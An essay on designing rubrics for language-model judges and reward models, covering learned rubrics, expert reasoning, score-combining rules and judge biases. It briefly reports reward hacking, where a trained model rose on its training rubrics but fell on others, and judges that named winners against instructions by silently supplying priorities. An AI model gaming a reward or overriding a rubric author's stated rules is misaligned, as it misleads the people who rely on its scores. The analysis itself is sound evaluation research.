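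In *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) report that rubrics drafted by language models often miss finer points of quality and include criteria that duplicate one another or reward worse responses. Their method splits broad criteria into narrower ones, repeatedly if necessary, and then filters out the redundant and misaligned ones.

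For the essay on closing a high street to cars, "uses evidence well" might be split into "gives figures for the effect on shops", "takes those figures from comparable towns" and "deals with evidence for the other side". A grader will find these easier to apply. But splitting can only spell out what a broad criterion already implies. If nobody thought of giving credit for original evidence, splitting "mechanics" and "organisation" will not produce that criterion. The rubric's author also needs some idea of which essays are better to filter out misaligned criteria, so the method still depends on preferences obtained some other way.

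Comparing strong answers can reveal criteria that nobody had thought of. If a rubric author compares a good essay with a poor one, she will probably find that the good one answers the question and has a clear structure. Nearly every competent essay does both, so these criteria no longer help once most of the essays are competent. Comparing two strong essays forces her to look for finer differences. Perhaps both are well organised and well sourced, but only one explains where delivery vans would unload. She might then add the criterion "deals with the practical problems that opponents would raise".

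But any two essays differ in many ways, and she may pick the wrong difference. The better essay may also be longer or have more headings, and a language model asked to explain the preference might mention those features first. She can guard against this by testing the new criterion on other pairs where experts have already chosen the better essay, which means those experts still set the standard.

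### Learning criteria from finished work

Criteria can come from work that experts have already published, without asking them for anything new. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes Reinforcement Learning from eXpert-Aligned Rubrics (RL-XAR), a method developed at Meta. The method takes passages written by experts, has a model write competing passages for the same context, and searches for rubrics that score the experts' passages higher.

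They first tested whether ordinary language-model judges already did this. They took computer science papers, removed the abstract, introduction, related-work section or conclusion, and had a model write a replacement of similar length from the rest of the paper. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 served as both writers and judges. When asked only which section was better, the judges preferred the model's version to the original in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons, depending on the writer and the judge. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, so a preference for whichever came first could not explain the result.

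Adding a rubric made the grading worse. GPT-5.6 wrote instructions for writing rubrics, and a model followed them to write a rubric for each missing section. With these standard rubrics, the model's version scored higher every time.

The early rubrics for introductions were mostly checklists of the paper's claims, methods and results. A human author leaves most of these out of the introduction because they belong elsewhere in the paper. A model that includes them all gets credit for every item, even though it has written a condensed version of the whole paper.

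Li and colleagues fixed this by revising the instructions for writing rubrics, so the changes would carry over to new papers. In each round, another model, Kimi K2.6, received the current instructions, the average scores and a summary of the training examples, starting with those where the human section had lost by the most. The summary included each criterion's name and weight and the judge's brief reasons, but not the sections. Kimi then rewrote the instructions to widen the gap between human and model scores "for genuine-quality reasons, not superficial tells". A length limit kept it from adding more and more criteria.

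The first trial used sections from 13 papers, eight for training and five for validation. Meta's own model, Muse Spark 1.1, wrote the rubrics, wrote the competing sections and judged the results. At the start, the human sections from the validation papers averaged 3.4 out of 10 and the model's averaged 7.6, a gap (human minus model) of −4.2. The gap became positive in the fourth of seven rounds and peaked at +2.76 in the fifth. By the end, the human average had risen to 5.0 and the model's had fallen to 2.7, so most of the change came from lower scores for the model's sections. Since +2.76 was the best of seven results on only 20 sections, it may be somewhat too high.

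The fifth-round instructions give 35% to 40% of the weight to staying within the section's proper scope, and the rest to selecting what matters, writing concisely and including the right details. An experienced author would recognise these as sensible criteria, and no expert had to name them. This is encouraging for finding tacit criteria that people could write down but never have.

But some of the resulting rules are too strict. One lets an abstract describe broad gains but forbids exact results, and another makes it a critical failure for a related-work section to name the paper's own method. The abstracts by Chakrabarty and colleagues and by Ruan and colleagues both give exact results, and Li and colleagues name their method, RL-XAR, in their related-work section. These rules would fail the previous section's test, in which experts try to think of excellent work that breaks a rule. Later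 rounds of learning may soften them, since the researchers expect that to happen to this first set of instructions in general.

The search method probably causes the excess. It looks for anything that separates human passages from a model's, and if models tend to include too much detail, a ban on detail will separate them well, even if good authors sometimes have reason to include it. Kimi was told to avoid superficial differences, but the scoring didn't enforce this.

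There is some evidence that the rubrics also track quality. When the researchers sorted human papers by ratings of their writing, the best group beat GPT-5.6 by 1.39 points, the middle group by 0.95 and the weakest by 0.37. But the ratings came from Muse Spark, a language model, and the researchers picked the 13 papers for the first trial because it had rated them highest out of 400. In this part of the study, "expert" therefore partly means "well written according to a language model".

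The researchers also assumed that the original sections were better than the replacements, and they report no blind comparison of the two by human readers. The assumption seems safe for a prize-winning novelist's work but less safe for the abstract of a computer science paper. If some of the replacements were better, the judges who preferred them were right, and the search then adjusted the rubrics to favor the worse text.

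### Training a writer on the learned rubrics

Li and colleagues then used the rubrics to train a fairly small model, Qwen3.5-27B, on 2,244 examples from 561 papers. After the first round of training, they learned a second set of rubrics that targeted the model's remaining faults, and trained it again on both sets. They kept a third set for testing. A larger Qwen model judged the outputs during training, and GPT-5.6 gave the final scores, which put the human authors at 10 on every set.

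| Writer | First set | Second set | Third set | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human authors | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Qwen before training | 8.1 | 10.4 | 8.4 | 8.1 |
| Qwen after one round | 11.0 | 7.0 | 8.4 | 7.0 |
| Qwen after two rounds | 11.3 | 10.4 | 9.6 | 9.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 9.4 | 11.2 | 9.6 | 9.4 |
| GPT-5.6 | 8.5 | 11.5 | 9.4 | 8.5 |

The researchers rank writers by their lowest score so that a model can't win by doing well on just one set of rubrics. The results in the table support this choice. After one round of training, Qwen beat the human authors on the rubrics it had trained on, but its score on the second set fell from 10.4 to 7.0, a mild case of reward hacking. The second round of training reversed the drop.

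When the models are compared by their lowest scores, the fully trained Qwen comes first. On the third set, the only one it hadn't trained on, it tied with Claude Opus 5.5. On the second set, eight of the ten models tested, including Qwen before any training, ranked above the human authors. This is odd for a measure of expert quality. It probably happened because the researchers built the set around the faults that remained in one trained model, and other models didn't share them. A learned rubric may therefore need renewing whenever the writer changes.

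For stories, the researchers used older novels by Nobel laureates and early Pulitzer winners, so the evidence of quality came from people. The model received about 2,500 words and had to write about 300 more. One round of training raised Qwen's score from 2.8 to 8.2, while the best other model, Claude Opus 5, scored 6.8. But this test used the same learned rubrics as the training, with only the judge changed, so the comparison favours Qwen.

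The gains were much smaller for Wikipedia sections, where the human examples came from articles that editors had reviewed and given a quality grade. Qwen rose from 2.7 to 4.0, far below GPT-5.6's 8.9. Li and colleagues attribute this partly to the weak judge they used in training. The learned rubrics also separated human from model writing less well, with a best gap in validation of 1.07 points, compared with 2.77 for stories. A small model may also lack the facts an encyclopedia section needs, even if it writes well.

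Human readers made only 38 judgements. In blind comparisons, the researchers preferred the trained Qwen's sections to the untrained model's 16 times to 2, using their own papers, and its stories 19 times to 1. The margins are large, and researchers are well placed to judge sections of their own papers. But these judges had developed the method themselves, and they compared the trained model only with its earlier version. Their judgements suggest that training improved a weak model's writing, but don't show that it writes better than the frontier models it beat on the rubrics, or nearly as well as the human authors.

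Jason Weston, one of the researchers, nevertheless announced in September 2026 that the team had solved the AI slop problem. Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026) contrasted that claim with the 38 judgements and noted that nobody outside Meta had tested the method. Li and colleagues are more careful in the paper, where they call their human tests small and preliminary and say that the rubrics may still favour their own model and don't fully capture expert quality.

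One of their side experiments found differences in style that the rubrics missed. Sentences in the human stories averaged 17 words. Qwen's averaged 13 before training and 27 afterwards, and it went from using too few semicolons to using too many. The researchers then added a small program that compared such features with the human text and lowered the reward when they differed too much. Sentences fell to about 20 words, a change many readers would notice within a paragraph, but the score from judges applying the rubric stayed at 8.2. Qualities that readers sense but rarely mention are sometimes easier to measure with a program than to describe in a criterion, though matching the average human sentence length does not make a story good.

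### Collecting expert reasoning instead of criteria

Zou and Xu (2026), in *Creative Quality Alignment*, argue that it is a mistake to judge a story by a list of criteria, because its qualities depend on one another. A character's psychology affects the plot, for instance, and the plot limits which tone will work. Graders who score each quality separately and add up the results miss how well the parts fit together.

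Zou and Xu had themselves tried a detailed list with six main dimensions, each with two or three subdivisions, some of which they divided again. Annotators could tell that a paragraph failed as a whole but couldn't assign the failure to any one category, and their answers became distorted when they had to choose. Zou and Xu give no data from this trial, though the problem resembles what Sadler observed among university markers. The trial is a good argument against forcing every judgement into a preset category, but a weaker one against lists in general, since a criterion can describe how well a part suits the whole, as "the metre suits the poem" does.

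Their alternative is to record how experts reason. An interviewer asks a fiction expert about specific choices in a story and keeps asking about the steps the expert skips, stopping when more questions would only lead the expert to invent reasons. A typical record starts with the expert's first judgement, adds a consideration that changes it, and ends with a final choice. An hour-long interview produces 10 to 20 records. The researchers fine-tuned a small existing model by training it further on about 100 of them.

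They tested it on 20 pairs of options for what should happen at some point in a story. Before and after training, they used the model's probabilities to calculate how strongly the story's constraints favoured the better option over the worse one. This margin grew after training (p = 0.041, meaning chance alone would produce a result at least this strong about 4% of the time). A control test on 20 factual pairs showed no improvement, so the training didn't simply make the model more confident about everything.

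However, the researchers tested the model at seven stages of training and chose this stage afterwards, partly because of its p-value. Only one other stage had a p-value below the usual threshold of 0.05, and neither result would remain significant after a strict correction for running seven tests.

Another measure got worse after training. The model assigned a lower probability to 20 passages from published literary works, and the drop was slightly larger than for factual texts. Zou and Xu reply that fine-tuning narrowed the range of text the model expects, and that this is separate from choosing between two options. But they also argue that judging and writing are a single ability in a language model, so improving one must improve the other. If that were true, a model with better literary judgement should not assign a lower probability to good literary prose.

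The experiment gives little reason to abandon lists, because nobody read the fine-tuned model's stories blind and the researchers didn't compare the model with one trained on a rubric. Their method also excludes some of an editor's most tacit judgements, such as "this sentence doesn't read right", because the expert can't turn them into reasoning that a model could learn from. An edited draft can preserve these judgements, since an editor can fix a sentence without explaining what was wrong with it.

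Someone writing a rubric could still read the interview transcripts for considerations that keep changing the expert's mind, write each one down as a criterion, and ask the expert to try it on new stories.

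## Combining the criteria into a verdict

A rubric author who has found sound criteria still needs a rule for combining the scores, and the wrong rule can put the weaker work first. Suppose markers score two essays on closing the high street, P and Q, from 1 to 5 on five equally weighted criteria:

| Criterion | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Argument | 4 | 5 |
| Evidence | 4 | 5 |
| Originality | 4 | 5 |
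| Organisation | 4 | 2 |
| Mechanics | 4 | 2 |
| Mean | 4.0 | 3.8 |

Essay P is competent throughout. Essay Q makes a fresh and well-supported case, but it wanders and has many spelling mistakes. Experts who read both agree with all ten scores and still prefer Q. The criteria and the scores are fine, so the problem must be averaging them.

### Five rules and their verdicts

Write x₁ to x₅ for an essay's scores, in the order above, and w₁ to w₅ for the weights, which add up to 1. Here is what five different rules do with P and Q:

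| Rule | Formula | P | Q | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₅x₅ | 4.0 | 3.8 | P |
| Threshold on every criterion | Pass if every xᵢ ≥ 3 | Pass | Fail | P |
| Single outstanding criterion | Top grade if at least one xᵢ ≥ 5 | No | Yes | Q |
| Disqualifying criterion | 0 if x₄ < 3, otherwise S | 4.0 | 0 | P |
| Interaction term | S + 0.05 × x₁ × x₂ | 4.80 | 5.05 | Q |

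The numbers in the formulas are choices too. If argument were the disqualifying criterion instead of organisation, both essays would keep their weighted sums and P would win only narrowly. Q would win even under the plain weighted sum if argument, evidence and originality together carried more than two-thirds of the weight.

Sadler takes the threshold rule and the outstanding-criterion rule from decision analysis, where researchers call them conjunctive and disjunctive. He suspects that markers already use such rules intuitively, possibly without knowing it, and perhaps use different ones at different grade levels. That would explain some of the gaps between a marker's overall impression and the formula's grade. He doesn't propose replacing addition with either rule.

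### Why addition favours the even essay

A weighted sum is fully compensatory, meaning that a high score on one criterion can make up for a low score on any other. P and Q therefore get similar totals even though they are very different essays. Sadler points out that addition also produces many middling totals. Five criteria scored from 1 to 5 allow 3,125 patterns of scores, of which only one averages 5.0 and 381 average exactly 3.0. Real scores aren't spread evenly over the patterns, but an essay still needs high marks on everything to reach the top. An uneven essay ends up nearer the middle, however good its best parts are.

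The crowded middle also helps explain why markers can agree on a grade but not on the criterion scores behind it. One marker might give an essay 5, 5, 5, 2, 2 and another 2, 2, 5, 5, 5, and both would report a total of 19.

Adding scores also assumes that a one-point step is worth the same everywhere on the scale. Sadler notes that this is hard to achieve or even test. In the example, the experts may think the step from good to outstanding matters more than the step from weak to adequate. If the rubric recorded outstanding work as 6 instead of 5, Q would average 4.4 and win.

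### Faults that no strength can offset

It is sometimes plainly wrong to let strength on one criterion make up for weakness on another. Sadler gives the example of a work that barely addresses the task. Giving it credit for neat presentation would only mislead the student.

Maloo (2026), in *KWBench*, uses a disqualifying rule for this reason. The benchmark has 223 professional tasks, such as assessing a takeover offer. Each task has five mandatory criteria, five "good-to-have" ones and five "ideal" ones, all of them yes-or-no. An answer that fails any mandatory criterion scores 0. Otherwise its score is

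0.40 + 0.35g + 0.25i,

where g and i are the shares of good-to-have and ideal criteria that it meets. In one task, a manager must write a formal improvement plan for a senior engineer who once sued a former employer. The plan may end up as evidence in court, where a single subjective goal could give the engineer's lawyer an opening. A clear timetable elsewhere in the plan wouldn't repair that.

Claude Opus 4.6, the best of the 16 models that Maloo tested in early 2026, met all the mandatory criteria on 27.9% of the tasks. On the tasks where it scored 0, it still met about 60% of the good-to-have criteria. A weighted sum would have given many of those answers a respectable score, although by Maloo's criteria they were based on a misreading of the problem.

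However, a disqualifying rule magnifies the judge's mistakes. If a judge wrongly marks 5% of met criteria as failed, and its errors are independent, about 23% of answers that meet all five mandatory criteria will score 0. Maloo told the judge to accept imperfect wording, which should make such errors rarer. But *KWBench* relies on a single judge and has no human baseline, so the number of undeserved zeros is unknown.

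By the same arithmetic, requiring an answer to meet every criterion becomes stricter as the list grows. An answer with a 95% chance of meeting each of 20 criteria has only a 36% chance of meeting them all (again assuming independence). *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (Mehta, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark from Surge AI with 10 to 40 criteria per task. The best model on its leaderboard in June 2026 met every criterion on only 40.4% of the tasks. Rubric writers who want disqualifying criteria should therefore use few of them, and only for faults that would make experts reject the work regardless of its other strengths.

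### When two criteria matter together

The interaction term in the example gives an essay extra credit for having both a strong argument and strong evidence. Excellent evidence adds little to an essay that has no argument to support, but a weighted sum gives the evidence the same credit whether or not there is an argument.

Six criteria can interact in 15 different pairs, and Sadler adds that there are more than 40 combinations of three or more. Anyone who tried to estimate all these interactions from a few dozen graded essays would mostly be fitting chance differences between the essays. Even without interactions, fitted weights did worse than equal ones in Dawes's data on graduate students. Sadler doubts that more elaborate formulas would be practical, and takes the number of interactions as a reason to judge the work as a whole.

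A rubric author who knows which interaction between criteria matters can often write it as a criterion of its own, such as "the evidence supports the argument that the essay actually makes". The marker then judges how the evidence and the argument fit together, and the formula for combining scores can stay simple.

She should also check that she has found the right repair. New weights would put Q first (say 0.25 for each of the first three criteria and 0.125 for the other two), but so would ranking any essay with a 5 above any essay without one, or adding the interaction term. One pair of essays can't show which of these matches what the experts value. Two more essays could. Suppose R scores 5, 2, 5, 5, 2 and T scores 5, 5, 2, 2, 5:

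| Comparison | New weights | Outstanding criterion | Interaction term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q against P | Q | Q | Q |
| R against P | P | R | P |
| T against P | P | T | T |

If the experts prefer T to P but P to R, for instance, only the interaction term fits. If they prefer R to P but P to T, none of the three repairs is right. Sadler suggests looking for outstanding works that don't excel on every criterion, and for works that are strong on every criterion but not good. He offers this as a test of whether a list of criteria covers enough, but it is also a useful way to find cases like these.

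### Rubrics that leave the winner open

Many rubrics list criteria without a rule for combining them and ask the judge which response is better overall. Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, show that such a rubric can leave the winner undetermined even when every score is exact. In their example, someone asks how to get to campus. One answer names two ways to travel and mentions the cost. The other picks one way and stays within 12 words. Each meets two of the four criteria. If the two criteria that favour the first answer are weighted 0.35 each and the other two 0.15 each, the first answer wins 0.70 to 0.30. If the weights are swapped, it loses by the same margin, and the rubric doesn't rule out either weighting.

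Pan and colleagues count a verdict as supported only if every weighting that the rubric permits gives the same winner. Essay Q scores 1 point higher than essay P on three criteria and 2 points lower on the other two. If each criterion can carry 10% to 30% of the weight, Q's lead over P ranges from −0.8 to +0.4, so neither essay is a supported winner. A judge that picks one anyway has supplied a priority that the rubric's author left out. Pan and colleagues call this "silent value completion" when the judge doesn't state the priority.

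The first experiment tested whether judges would withhold a verdict when told to. Six fairly small open-weight models received a list showing which of two responses was better on each of five criteria, so they had no text to misread. They were told to name a winner only if one response was better on at least one criterion and worse on none. If the criteria conflicted, they had to answer that the result was undetermined. All six models handled every case without a conflict correctly, but on 1,345 conflicts they still named a winner between 9% and 81% of the time, depending on the model.

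Some of these choices depended on which response came first. Across the six models, 577 choices stayed the same when the researchers swapped the order, and all of them favoured the response that was ahead on more criteria, even though the instructions banned majority voting. A majority is not a neutral default, because it would put Q ahead of P by three criteria to two, whereas the average puts P ahead.

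Switching on reasoning nearly eliminated the problem, with three models breaking the rule twice in 9,720 judgements. But reasoning can't recover a rule the author never wrote. GPT-6.1-sol, a more capable model, read the full responses for 200 conflicting pairs, each in both orders. When the prompt included the rule, it never named a winner. When the prompt left the trade-offs open, it named one in 176 of the 400 judgements, and in 119 of those it stated no priority to justify the choice. The output format also differed between the two conditions, so the missing rule may not account for the whole change.

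The researchers next used MultiPref, a dataset in which four people compared each pair of responses on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness and also gave an overall preference. The main test, which used no language-model judge, applied a rule to one person's three ratings: a response wins if it is ahead on at least one criterion and behind on none. Across 2,707 comparisons, the rule's result disagreed with that person's overall preference 16 times, or 0.6%. When the researchers replaced the person's ratings with the average of the other three people's, disagreements rose to 780, or 28.8%. The gap was similar when they used just one other person's ratings, so averaging wasn't the cause.

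The rule was the same both times, so the extra errors came entirely from the ratings. The 0.6% error rate probably understates how often the rule fails, because people who already have a favourite may adjust their ratings to match it, as Sadler's markers did. But the 28.8% suggests that even a flawless rule will often give the wrong verdict if the scores come from someone who sees the responses differently.

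Language model judges can miss a conflict between criteria even when they correctly apply the rule for combining them. On 23 MultiPref pairs, all four people agreed on which response was better on each criterion, and the criteria favoured different responses. Both models were told not to name a winner in such cases, but GPT-6.1-sol named one in 16 of 45 valid judgements and the smaller Qwen3.8-27B in 35 of 46. They had applied the rule correctly to their own scores, which showed no conflict. The sample is small, but it shows why checking that a verdict follows from the judge's scores isn't enough.

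An author who needs a winner more often can declare a partial trade-off by limiting how much weight each criterion can carry. Pan and colleagues tried this with four criteria on HUMAINE, another set of human comparisons. The strict rule decided 78.0% of 30,425 comparisons and picked the wrong response in 0.9% of those where the person had a clear preference. Letting each criterion carry between 20% and 40% of the weight decided another 756, with an error rate of 3.9%. A more cautious version, which let safety carry up to 55%, left 238 of those 756 undecided because the other response was better only on safety. A developer could reasonably want a person to review those cases.

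Experts who can't name weights can instead choose between works that are better on different criteria. For example, preferring Q to P implies that the first three criteria carry more than two-thirds of the weight, if a weighted sum is the right rule. The researchers used up to four such choices from each of 80 MultiPref raters. No set of weights fitted two of the raters' choices. For the other raters, the method decided some extra comparisons, but it was wrong on 16 of the 106 where the rater had a clear preference, so a handful of choices is evidently too few to trust. Pan and colleagues also note that vetoes, strict priorities and interactions between criteria need separate rules.

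### Yes-or-no items or scales

The way a rubric records each judgement can also change the winner. Suppose the author turns all five criteria into yes-or-no items. If the pass mark is 4, P passes all five items and Q passes three. If the pass mark is 5, P passes none and Q still passes three.

Rao and Callison-Burch offer some evidence that a language-model judge matches reference labels more often on yes-or-no criteria than on ordered scales. They tested Gemini 3 Flash on 100 artificial chatbot conversations. It matched the labels 87% of the time on factual accuracy, the one yes-or-no criterion, but only 38% to 58% of the time on four criteria with ordered levels, such as helpfulness. On those four, it was within one level 85% to 93% of the time, and it chose the ends of the scales too often.

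Rao and Callison-Burch point out that this comparison is confounded, because factual accuracy may be easier to judge than helpfulness. It is also easier to be right by chance with two options than with several, and a language model wrote both the conversations and the labels. Rao and Callison-Burch advise using yes-or-no items where there is a defensible threshold and ordered levels where the gradations mean something. For example, a yes-or-no item suits the question of whether a fix for an online shop prevents a double charge, but giving both P's good argument and Q's excellent one a pass would hide the difference between them.

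### Fine or coarse criteria

Mehta and colleagues recommend "maximum viable atomicity", which means splitting a criterion only down to the smallest unit that still means something. They think the common advice that each criterion should test only one thing does harm if people take it literally. Suppose a rubric writer splits "backs its main claim with a correct figure" into "gives a figure" and "the figure is correct". An essay with an invented figure now gets half the credit, although most readers would think it worse than an essay with no figure.

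Splitting a criterion also changes the weights unless the author prevents it. If she divides "argument" into three items and weights all seven items equally, P still averages 4.0, but Q, which scores 5 on each new item, rises from 3.8 to 4.14 and overtakes P. Dividing "mechanics" into three instead would lower Q to 3.29. The author can avoid this by dividing the original criterion's weight among its parts.

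Surge AI also advises rubric writers to restate what the user wants and why before they write criteria. For example, a user who is summarising an economics article in Spanish and asks for help with the language doesn't need beginner's vocabulary. Writers should also test each criterion on the judge, using a reference response they have graded by hand and a version edited so that the correct verdict flips. One judge failed a poem for alliteration because it contained the words "his heart", so the writer changed the criterion to specify repeated stressed consonants. For training, Surge AI recommends tasks on which models sometimes succeed, since a model learns little from tasks that it always passes or always fails.

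These are sensible suggestions, but Surge AI sells expert-written data to AI developers, so it has a commercial interest in showing that expert rubrics work. After Mehta and colleagues trained a small model on about 900 of their tasks, it met an average of 73.4% of the criteria on other tasks from the same set, up from 57.9%. This suggests that the rubrics are useful for training. But the result came from a single training run, and they didn't compare it with runs that used finer or coarser criteria, so it can't show that this level of detail is the right one. They say that tests are still needed to show which design choices matter.

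### Rewards and penalties

A rubric can reward meeting a requirement or penalise breaking it. Suppose a rubric has four ordinary criteria plus "contains no invented quotations", all with equal weight. A blank page meets only the last one and scores 0.2. If the rubric instead subtracts points for invented quotations, the blank page scores 0.

Mehta and colleagues build this distinction into their formula:

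reward = (share of required criteria met) + α × (share of bonus criteria met) − β × (share of penalty criteria violated).

The author chooses α and β. A bonus criterion can only raise the reward, and a penalty criterion can only lower it. However, α and β were both zero when the paper's small model was trained, so that experiment didn't test whether bonuses and penalties help.

Rao and Callison-Burch use negative weights for penalties. Their software adds up the weighted results, divides by the total of the positive weights and limits the score to between 0 and 1. Once an essay has reached 0, further faults don't lower its score, which matters if the rubric is meant to distinguish bad essays from terrible ones. If a rubric has only negative criteria, the score starts at 1 and falls with each fault. A blank page could then get full marks, so such a rubric also needs at least one positive criterion.

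### A formula or an overall judgement

Sadler mentions a less common way to use a rubric. The marker records a level for each criterion, looks at the pattern and decides on a grade without calculating anything. This avoids the problems with addition, but not those with preset criteria. A marker can decide that Q's three outstanding scores outweigh its two weak ones without having settled in advance how much each is worth.

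A language model can trade one criterion off against another if it receives the whole rubric and returns one grade. The judges in *KWBench* and in Rao and Callison-Burch's software can't do this because they receive one criterion at a time. Only the formula that combines their scores can then account for how argument and evidence work together. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) compares the two approaches in model training.

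Q seems to favour the overall judgement, but tests by Pan and colleagues show that a judge free to weigh the criteria may choose a priority that the author would reject, and may not report it. A fixed formula at least applies a priority that people can read and dispute.

An author can get much of the benefit of both by having the judge score each criterion separately, combining the scores with a published formula, and then asking an expert to review close results and scores that are very uneven across criteria. The expert may overrule the formula but has to write down why. Each reversal gives the author another pair like P and Q for testing the next version of the formula.

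## What automated graders reward when they apply a rubric

Even a well-chosen rule for combining scores gives the wrong grade if the scores are wrong. A language-model judge may interpret a criterion differently from the person who wrote it, give a score that barely depends on the work, or lack the knowledge to check whether the work meets the criterion. When judges grade prose, many of their errors favour work that is fluent, complete and tidy, so these errors don't cancel out over many essays as random errors mostly would.

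### Settling what a criterion means

"Treats the other side fairly" would be a reasonable criterion for the essay on closing a high street to cars. One editor might take it to mean that the essay must answer its opponents' best argument, and another that it must not mock them. An essay that politely ignores that argument fails on the first reading and passes on the second. A judge that has to answer yes or no must use one reading, and its verdict won't show that the criterion had another.

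*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) describes this problem in settings well beyond grading. The paper uses "ambiguity collapse" for cases where a language model meets a term with several legitimate interpretations and picks one, bypassing the discussion in which people would normally work out what the term should mean. This includes vague terms as well as ambiguous ones. "Harmful" is ambiguous because the harm could be physical, emotional or reputational, while "tall" is vague because it has one meaning but no exact boundary. A rubric criterion can be both ambiguous and vague. Even after the rubric's author has decided that fairness means answering the best opposing argument, the judge still has to decide whether half a sentence counts as an answer.

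People also settle what words mean, but Gur-Arieh and colleagues see three differences when a model does it. One model answers so many people's questions that its habits of interpretation spread widely. Users often treat its confident answer as final, where they might have argued with a colleague. And courts and committees, unlike a model, fix the meaning of a term by a known procedure and give reasons that others can challenge. The copy-editors who tested a list of slop features for Shaib and colleagues met and agreed on what "fluency" meant, but an automated judge may apply one reading to 10,000 essays without anyone discussing it. Its scores will look reliable, and whoever wrote the rubric may never learn that the criterion had two meanings.

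The argument is conceptual and includes no estimate of how often the problem changes a result. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also accept that a model often has to choose an interpretation to be useful. A rubric author therefore doesn't need to remove every vague word. She can write out the interpretations she can think of, have the judge grade the same 30 essays under each, and see how many verdicts change. If hardly any do, she can leave the wording alone.

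### Verdicts that barely depend on the work

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a judge's verdicts could be predicted without access to the graded work. Four fairly small models answered health questions from HealthBench, and a judge, Qwen2.5-7B, decided whether the answers met the physicians' criteria. A classifier trained only on the text of the criteria predicted the verdicts better than chance, with scores above 0.5 and in some cases above 0.8, even after the researchers adjusted for unequal numbers of passes and failures. A similar test on criteria for research questions gave a similar result.

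This doesn't yet show that the judge did anything wrong, because some criteria are easier to meet than others. Nearly every reply will tell a worried patient to see a doctor if the symptoms get worse, but few will name the correct starting dose of a drug. So someone could partly predict even a perfect judge's verdicts from the wording of the criteria.

Bagaria and colleagues therefore ran two further tests. In the first, another model wrote a pair of answers to the same question, one that should meet a given criterion and one that should violate it. The judge gave the two answers different verdicts in only 37.7% of 493 pairs. In the second, they kept the answer and reversed the criterion. The judge changed its verdict 16.8% of the time on answers from one model and 32.2% on answers from another.

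Some of these failures may come from the tests rather than the judge. A small model wrote the test material, and the researchers' checks may have missed bad pairs. In the second test, the verdict should sometimes stay the same when the criterion is reversed. For example, an answer that never mentions blood tests fails both "recommends a blood test" and "advises against a blood test". The researchers argue that the problem isn't caused by limited model capacity, but they tested only one judge, a small model from 2024, and more capable models may well do better.

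The first test is still worth copying because it needs no expert grades. It is a larger version of Surge AI's check with an edited response. The rubric's author can remove the evidence from a response and have the judge grade it again. If the verdict on "backs each claim with evidence" stays the same, the judge's score on that criterion means little.

### When the judge can see fluency but not accuracy

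*Learning to Judge* (Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi, 2026) had five language models score four kinds of text against criteria written by people, and compared the results with human scores. The correlations were roughly 0.8 to 0.9 for chatbot replies and dialogue, around 0.5 for news summaries, and below 0.3 for summaries of biomedical papers. The models' scores were close to people's for clarity, fluency and engagement, but not for factual accuracy.

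The same criterion could also be easy to grade in one kind of text and hard in another. The models' coherence scores stayed close to people's for dialogue, where a reply is coherent if it follows from what came before, but diverged for summaries, where coherence depends on how the whole document fits together. The models were much better at reproducing their own scores than at matching human ones, so checking their consistency would not have revealed the divergence.

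The models in this study, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, are now old, and newer ones know more biomedicine. Correlations also depend on how much the texts differ in quality and how consistently people scored them, so the four figures aren't strictly comparable. But their order is plausible, because a judge can assess a sentence's fluency from the sentence alone, while checking a claim about a drug trial takes knowledge of the subject or access to the original paper.

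This difference can change a rubric's effective weights without anyone editing the rubric. Suppose a rubric weights fluency and accuracy equally, and a judge's scores correlate 0.9 with true fluency and 0.3 with true accuracy. If the two qualities are independent and the judge's scores vary equally on both, an improvement in fluency raises the expected total three times as much as an equal improvement in accuracy.

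### Criteria that models write

This bias can enter before grading starts, because many developers have language models draft the criteria. According to the survey by Chen and colleagues, rubrics written by models favour surface features such as format and length, and neglect unstated requirements such as feasibility and safety. The survey cites *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which collected 1,147 pairs of responses in which people had already chosen the better one.

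The response pairs were chosen to be hard to judge. In some, the worse response was at least one and a half times as long as the better one, had neater formatting, or sounded more confident. Annotators then wrote two to ten yes-or-no criteria for each task from the instruction alone, so that the responses couldn't influence them. Judges picked the better response about 27 percentage points more often with the annotators' criteria than with their own.

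Zhang and colleagues think the models fail to infer rules that the instruction doesn't state. A request for a walking tour for elderly people implies rest breaks and accessible routes. A model that misses this might instead list "gives a time for each stop" and "uses clear headings", and a judge following that list would reward a well-formatted tour that elderly people can't walk.

The 27-point gap shows that the models' criteria were worse at identifying the better response, but it doesn't by itself show that they favored format and length. Such a bias would help explain the gap, because so many of the worse responses had appealing formatting and length. For the same reason, the gap is probably smaller on ordinary pairs.

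A bad rubric can make a grader less accurate than it would be without one. Chen and colleagues report that in tests by Shen and colleagues, GPT-4o's accuracy on the JudgeBench benchmark fell from 55.6% with no rubric to 42.9% with rubrics that a model had written without further refinement.

### Length, position and self-preference

Researchers have known for years that a response's length, its position in a comparison and its author can sway language-model judges. Length and position biases have shrunk, though not equally. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026), none of the five judges from 2026 showed a position bias, but all five showed a bias related to length. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) puts the effect of length at about a tenth of what studies of 2023-era judges reported, but notes that this figure comes from a single rubric for comparing pairs of responses.

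The direction of the bias can also vary. *Judging the Judges* (2026) reports that three of five judges preferred responses padded with filler, while Claude preferred the shorter version and GPT-4o was nearly neutral. All five usually preferred the longer response when the shorter one was incomplete. An author should therefore test her own judge by adding filler to a few essays and checking whether their scores rise.

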